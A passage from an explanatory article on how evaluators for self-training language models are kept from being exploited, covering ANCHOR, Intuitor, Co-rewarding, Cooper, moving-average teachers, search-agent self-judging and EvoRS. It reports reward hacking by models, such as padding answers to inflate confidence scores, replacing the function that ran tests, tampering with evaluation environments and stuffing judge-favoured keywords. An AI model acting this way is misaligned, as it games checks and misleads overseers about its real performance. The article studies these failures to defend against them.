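A program is not biased towards familiar text, but it checks only what its specification states. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, which may not be the problem the developers meant to pose. Code can pass every test and still fail on an untested input.

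### ANCHOR

A separate model can also supervise a student without scoring it. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a supervisor to two systems, Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR) and R-Zero, in which models train on tasks they set for themselves. The supervisor, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, reviews the tasks, the reasoning, the answers and the results of automatic checks. It points out errors and risks but does not supply corrected answers. A summary of its comments goes into the student's instructions for the next step, and the reward stays the same.

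The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter student, in per cent. Attacks are attempts to draw out harmful answers, so a lower success rate is better. The last column shows how often the model resisted opportunities for reward hacking.

| Training | Coding | Mathematics | Successful attacks | Resistance to reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 61.2 | 39.2 | 19.2 | 61.0 |
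| R-Zero | 65.5 | 44.7 | 12.8 | 34.1 |
| R-Zero with fixed safety instructions | 65.3 | 44.8 | 11.2 | 43.9 |
| R-Zero with ANCHOR | 64.6 | 44.9 | 7.9 | 73.2 |

R-Zero made the model much more prone to reward hacking, but the supervisor more than reversed this. Fixed instructions produced only part of the improvement, so the supervisor's comments seem to have mattered.

This was the best of six cases. For a 7-billion-parameter AZR student, resistance rose from 36.6% to 46.3%, still below the model's 56.1% before training. It did not change for the smallest student. The reported rates are all consistent with a 41-item test, in which each item is worth 2.4 points, so small differences are weak evidence.

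The supervisor was most useful when it drew on an independent check. Shi and colleagues removed its comments on one stage at a time. Performance fell by an average of 14.3% across the five measures without its feedback on the results of automatic checks, and by 1.7% without its comments on the final answers. Larger supervisors brought modest further gains. Every student and supervisor was a Qwen model, so the experiment does not show whether a supervisor from another family would have done better.

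### Keeping the scorer out of reach

A scorer with different weights, or no weights at all, offers little protection if the student can rewrite it or read its answers. Wang and colleagues distinguish exploiting an evaluator's judgement from altering the evaluation environment, for example by rewriting tests or interfering with logs. Wong and colleagues' programming student did the latter when it replaced the function that ran its tests.

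*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes the problem in agents that improve their own instructions. On contract-analysis tasks, runs that exploited the evaluation scored 47 out of 47. The same instructions scored 32 out of 47 (68.1%) in a cleaned environment without tools.

Developers can run the scorer on a separate machine, keep its files and answers away from the student, and record scores where the student cannot change them, but the scores still carry information about what the scorer rewards. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes another case, in which the system detected that a judge gave great weight to certain keywords and began every explanation with a standard paragraph full of them. The system broke no rules and used no tools, and its scores rose although the paragraph added nothing.

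## Updating the teacher during training

Once a student has found the keywords that a fixed evaluator overrates, it can keep using them until training stops. Developers can instead update the evaluator as the student changes, by retraining it on new labels, moving its weights towards the student's, or rewriting its instructions. Any of these may remove an error that the student is exploiting, but may also introduce new errors.

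A fixed evaluator also becomes outdated as the student changes. Developers usually fit and test it on text that the student, or models like it, could write before training, and high accuracy on that text is weak evidence of accuracy on what the student writes 200 steps later. Updating the evaluator along with the student keeps it closer to the student's current text, but the evaluator can learn the student's mistakes and then reward them.

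### A fixed scorer that failed early

Intuitor, which rewards a model for self-certainty (confidence in its own text), provides some of the strongest evidence against freezing. Intuitor normally computes this score with the student's current weights. Zhao and colleagues compared this with a version that used a frozen copy of the starting model to score the student's text. They used smaller batches than in their main runs, with 224 solutions per update.

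Around step 100, the student with the fixed scorer learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. Its answers suddenly became much longer, and its accuracy on validation problems collapsed. The student with the live scorer did not do this, and its training stayed stable.

Padding can work because self-certainty is an average over tokens. Suppose a solution has 300 tokens with an average self-certainty of 10, and the student adds 200 tokens of easy, predictable text with an average of 16. The score becomes

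(300 × 10 + 200 × 16) / 500 = 12.4

although the solution is no better.

It is less clear why the live scorer held up, since easy text should raise its score too. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the reward changing along with the student, but they do not test how this helps. Training may also make the live model more confident about ordinary solutions, so that padding gains less. If the original solution's 300 tokens came to average 15, the same padding would raise the score by only 0.4 points instead of 2.4. A fixed scorer would keep scoring the original solution at 10, so the same padding would always add 2.4 points.

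The live score also remained informative in Intuitor's main experiments. After training, the model was more confident about all its answers to MATH500 problems, but its confidence still separated correct answers from incorrect ones. The separation was clearer than in the model trained with correct answers.

Assuming seven solutions per problem, the fixed scorer failed after the student had seen about 3,200 problems, less than half of the training set. The live scorer's stability may also have been temporary, because self-scored training eventually made models worse in longer runs by He and colleagues.

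In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models on the same MATH problems for 170 to 220 steps, and on the larger DAPO-14k set for 300 to 330 steps. They tested three live rewards: self-certainty, low entropy and majority vote. With all three, validation accuracy rose quickly and later collapsed on both sets of problems. After training on DAPO-14k, Qwen3-4B-Base reached only 44.8% on GSM8K with self-certainty as the reward, compared with 85.1% when rewarded for correct answers.

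A fixed confidence score can therefore fail sooner than one that is updated during training, but updating may only delay the failure. Developers who use either need to stop training early or use other evidence of correctness. Some fixed scorers last longer, and RLFR's frozen probes remained useful for 360 steps.

### Cooper

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) updated a reward model throughout training and used a program to keep it accurate. The reward model, VerifyRM, has 1.5 billion parameters. It reads a mathematics problem, the reference answer and the student's solution, and estimates the probability that the solution is correct.

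To train VerifyRM, Hong and colleagues collected 65,000 solutions from eleven language models. They labelled each solution with both Qwen3-4B and Math-Verify, a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference. They kept the 58,700 solutions on which the two labels agreed. VerifyRM reached 89.4% accuracy on a test of answer checking, ahead of a competing model with 9 billion parameters.

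Math-Verify seldom accepts a wrong answer, but it often rejects a right one in an unexpected format. On the same test, 345 of the 360 answers it accepted were right (96%), but it missed 204 of the 549 right answers. Cooper therefore relies on the program mainly to identify correct solutions. Each training step works as follows:

1. The student writes 16 solutions to each problem, and VerifyRM scores them.
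2. Math-Verify checks the solutions, and the software picks one that passes as the correct example, y⁺.
3. A helper model rewrites this solution so that it ends in a wrong answer, y⁻. If Math-Verify does not reject the rewrite, the helper tries again.
4. A policy-gradient update makes the student's higher-scoring solutions more likely.
5. A second update trains VerifyRM to score y⁺ above y⁻.

The second update minimises

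−log σ( m_φ(y⁺) − m_φ(y⁻) )

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). This is the Bradley–Terry rule used for human preferences. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the correct example leads by two points. If the software cannot build a valid pair for a problem, it leaves that problem out of the second update.

The table shows final accuracy on MATH500, in per cent.

| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
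|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.63 | 29.58 |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.55 | 34.20 |
| VerifyRM, fixed | 29.70 | 20.70 |
| VerifyRM, updated (Cooper) | 58.05 | 34.88 |

With the fixed reward model, the Qwen student's accuracy fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while its training reward jumped to nearly 1. Accuracy presumably kept falling, since the final figure is 29.70%. Hong and colleagues report that this student averaged 38.91% across five benchmarks, but the five scores they list average 29.17%, so the collapse was worse than their reported average suggests. With the updated reward model, the average reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy did not collapse.

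VerifyRM's accuracy on the answer-checking test stayed at about 89.7% after the updates. The updates probably helped by correcting its errors in scoring the student's own text, which that test does not cover. Each wrong example is a rewrite of a correct one, so the two share much of their style. If the student adopts a phrase that VerifyRM overrates, the phrase is likely to appear in both examples, so VerifyRM cannot use it to tell them apart.

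The outside information in this process comes from the reference answers, which Math-Verify compares with new solutions at every step. Its check on the rewrites is less reliable than its check on the correct examples, because 28% of the answers it rejected on the test were right. That share is probably smaller among the rewrites, since the helper deliberately changes the answer. The student must also keep producing some correct solutions, or Math-Verify will have no examples to select.

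Cooper scored only half a point higher than Math-Verify alone on MATH500, a difference of two or three questions out of 500. When Hong and colleagues rounded VerifyRM's scores to 0 or 1, Cooper reached 57.15%, slightly less than Math-Verify alone. A developer with a reliable program therefore loses little by using it directly as the reward. Updating a learned evaluator makes more sense when the program can confirm some good outputs but misses many others. If each batch held 512 problems, the runs lasted about 190 steps, so they don't show how an updated reward model would behave during a run of a thousand steps.

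### Moving-average teachers

Q-learning systems used a method similar to moving-average teachers earlier. Q-learning is a kind of reinforcement learning where a model estimates how much future reward each action will bring. The training target for an action is the reward just received plus the model's own estimate for the next situation, so each update also moves the targets, which can make training unstable. Deep Q-learning systems from the 2010s computed the targets with a second copy of the model, called a target network, and only occasionally updated it to match the main model. Later systems moved the copy a little towards the main model at every step.

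BYOL, a 2020 method for learning from unlabelled images, also uses a moving-average copy of the network as a teacher. The network learns to predict the representation that this copy gives to a different view of the same image. SimSiam later avoided representation collapse without a moving average, so averaging is not essential for preventing it.

If the student stops changing, each step multiplies the gap between it and the teacher by α. At α = 0.99, the gap halves in about 69 steps (ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69). At α = 0.9999, halving takes about 6,900 steps, so the teacher would hardly move during a run of a few hundred steps.

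Zhang and colleagues use a moving-average teacher in a method called Co-rewarding-II. The teacher writes eight solutions to each problem, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. The student also writes eight solutions and earns a reward of 1 for each one that matches. The same teacher serves as the reference model in the KL penalty, so the method does not need another model in memory. At step k of K, the teacher's weights φ and the student's weights θ combine as

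φ_k = α_k · φ_{k−1} + (1 − α_k) · θ_k
α_k = 1 − ½ · (α_end − α_start) · (1 + cos(πk/K))

with α_start = 0.99 and α_end = 0.9999. The teacher moves fastest at the beginning, when α is about 0.99. Halfway through, α is about 0.995, which corresponds to a half-life of about 140 steps. Although Zhang and colleagues describe a schedule that ends at 0.9999, their formula ends at 1, where the teacher stops moving.

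Multiplying the successive values of α gives the share of the starting weights that remains in the teacher. This share is about 37% after 200 steps and about 23% after 300. The teacher in these experiments therefore stayed partly anchored to the starting model, which may explain some of its stability.

The table compares accuracy on MATH500, in per cent, with a column for each source of reward. Zhang and colleagues did not test a fixed teacher with Qwen2.5-7B.

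| Student and training problems | Correct answers | Self-certainty | Student's vote | Fixed teacher's vote | Moving-average teacher's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH | 82.6 | 80.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO-14k | 86.6 | 82.0 | 78.6 | 78.0 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | 47.0 | 43.4 | 46.8 | 47.0 | 49.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, DAPO-14k | 49.4 | 42.4 | 42.8 | 45.0 | 49.8 |
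| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 76.4 | 72.8 | 74.4 | – | 73.6 |

The moving-average teacher beat the fixed one in all four comparisons here, and in 29 of 32 counting the other seven benchmarks. Its results against the live rewards were mixed. Self-certainty did better for Qwen3-8B-Base on DAPO-14k, and the student's own vote did slightly better for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B also scored lower on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, with the moving-average teacher (8.3%) than with its own vote (15.5%). Its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 44.8% before training to 37.5%.

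When the student voted on its own answers, the accuracy of the pseudo-labels improved briefly and then fell almost to zero. The accuracy of the fixed teacher's labels barely changed, while that of the moving-average teacher's labels steadily improved.

Zhang and colleagues' fixed teacher did not fail as Intuitor's fixed scorer had, probably because it never saw the student's text. Intuitor's scorer rated that text, so the student could raise its score by padding. Zhang and colleagues' teacher solved each problem itself, and the student could earn a reward only by giving the same final answer. A fixed teacher of this kind can still become outdated.

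Zhang and colleagues also tried making the votes harder to game without a separate teacher. In Co-rewarding-I, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model rewrites each problem in different words, and the student's most common answer to one version becomes the pseudo-label for the other. Training was stable on the MATH problems but collapsed on DAPO-14k, whereas Co-rewarding-II was stable on both. When developers have only a model's own votes to train on, a slowly updated teacher is therefore a better choice than a live one, at least for runs of a few hundred steps.

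### When the majority is wrong from the start

Neither a fixed teacher nor a slowly updated one can detect that its most common answer is wrong. In the earlier example, a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.4. If this model is the teacher and writes eight solutions, the wrong answer wins the majority vote about 71% of the time, with ties broken at random. For a fixed teacher, these odds stay the same throughout training.

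Updating the teacher as a moving average of the student can make the teacher's errors worse, because averaging slows the feedback from the student but doesn't reverse it. Suppose the student soon gives the wrong answer 90% of the time, and the teacher's probabilities change in proportion to its weights. At α = 0.99, the teacher would give the wrong answer 75% of the time after 69 steps, and that answer would win about 93% of the votes.

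Unless many of the other problems involve the same misconception, what the student learns from them can still correct the answer, as Wilson and colleagues' results suggest. A moving-average teacher, unlike a fixed one, can absorb that improvement and change its vote, which would explain why its labels became more accurate in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

Zhang and colleagues' runs were also too short to show that fixed votes are safe. A longer run by He and colleagues, which used precomputed votes, ended in collapse, although reusing the starting model's text may have contributed. Before using either kind of teacher, developers can check its votes on a small sample of problems with known answers.

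### Refreshing a judge with real or self-generated labels

In *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. They first compared three evaluators: a program that looked for the reference answer in the student's response, a judge that was a fixed copy of the starting model, and a judge that shared the student's current weights. Both judges led to better results than the program. The judge that shared the student's weights led to the best results, and the student's accuracy was still rising when training ended.

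This live judge had an advantage over confidence rewards because it could search for evidence before deciding. It shared weights with the student, so it could get better at checking as training improved the student's ability to search.

Sun and colleagues then built a system called Agentic Self-Learning, in which one model writes questions, answers them and judges the answers. The model is trained in each role in turn. The reward for writing a question is the entropy of the judge's verdicts on several answers to it. The entropy is 0.47 bits if nine answers in ten pass and reaches its maximum of 1 bit if half pass. This reward is meant to encourage questions that are neither too easy nor too hard for the student.

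When Sun and colleagues left out the judge's training, the system worked well for two cycles. In the third, the question writer began producing questions so difficult, or even unanswerable, that the judge's verdicts were close to random. Random verdicts split almost evenly, so these questions earned high rewards, but the student had little to learn from them and its progress stalled. The question writer, rather than the student, had exploited the judge's weakness.

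The experiment left out training aimed at judging, but it was not a clean test of freezing. Sun and colleagues describe the three roles as sharing weights, so training the other two could have changed the judge as well.

They then restored that training, using the judge's own earlier verdicts as labels and rewarding it for giving the same verdict again. This reduced the exploitation and let the system improve for longer before levelling off, even though the labels contained no new outside information.

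The likely explanation is the same sharpening that occurs with majority votes. If the judge accepts an answer 70% of the time, accepting it again matches an earlier verdict 70% of the time, and rejecting it matches only 30%. Training therefore makes the judge accept that answer more consistently. This leaves less randomness for the question writer to exploit, but the sharpening happens whether the answer is right or wrong. In this case the judge became more accurate on a separate test with known answers, so the added consistency mostly improved its verdicts.

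Adding real labels raised the student's final accuracy above what it reached with self-generated labels alone. In the third cycle, Sun and colleagues added labelled examples equal to 1% of the data used to train Search-R1, an earlier search agent. They built these from questions with known answers, adding wrong answers written by GPT-4o-mini.

Sun and colleagues recommend using self-generated labels for most of training and adding a small number of real ones near the end. Their evidence better supports using real labels than adding them late, because they added them only in the third cycle. The results also come from one model and one type of task. In Cooper, a program supplied new checks at every step. Where such checks are expensive, developers could save some for later in training, when the judge has to assess questions and answers unlike those it started with.

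### Repairing the reward automatically

Developers can also change a reward without retraining the judge. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for creative writing and roleplay, where no program can check the answers. The judge was Qwen3.5-27B, and the reward system around it specified what to assess, how to score it, and how to combine the scores.

Every five training steps, an AI agent examined the student's recent answers and their scores. If it found a fault in the reward, it proposed several revisions. The software then scored the same answers with the current reward and each revision. It adopted a revision only if that revision corrected the faulty scores, left the sound ones largely unchanged, and still distinguished between answers to the same prompt.

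The way scores are combined can matter as much as the criteria. Li and colleagues give the example of an answer that contains unsupported statistics but scores 9 out of 10 on each of ten criteria. Adding an eleventh criterion for evidence, on which the answer scores 0, lowers its average only to 8.2, while subtracting five points for unsupported statistics lowers it to 4.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. Quality is the average rating from three language models that were not used in training. The gaming columns show how often answers contained patterns that Li and colleagues had defined as reward hacking before they compared the methods.

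| Reward used in training | Writing quality | Gaming in writing (%) | Roleplay quality | Gaming in roleplay (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.9 | 7.7 | 60.9 | 6.1 |
| One fixed rubric for the task | 56.3 | 13.8 | 59.9 | 7.4 |
| A fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 14.7 | 60.0 | 8.5 |
| Criteria added during training | 56.2 | 11.0 | 59.6 | 9.6 |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5 | 65.7 | 5.3 |

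The fixed rubrics improved writing but nearly doubled the rate of gaming, and they slightly worsened roleplay. Adding new criteria during training did not solve the problem. EvoRS had the highest average quality on both tasks and was the only method in the table that reduced gaming below its starting rate. Its advantage over the best fixed rubric in writing was small, at less than half a point.

Li and colleagues also trained a new student from the start with the final reward from an EvoRS run, keeping that reward unchanged. Quality was 56.3 in writing and 60.6 in roleplay, well short of EvoRS's 65.7 in roleplay. Developers therefore could not have matched EvoRS simply by writing its final reward in advance. The reward may have suited only a student late in training, or the new student may have had enough time to learn how to exploit it.

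Removing the option to keep the current reward also lowered roleplay quality, to 63.9, which suggests that some revisions made the reward worse. For tasks like these, the results support keeping the reward fixed for short periods and testing each replacement on the same answers before adopting it. That test depends on the agent's diagnosis of which scores are faulty, so a flaw that both the agent and the judge overlook would stay in the reward.
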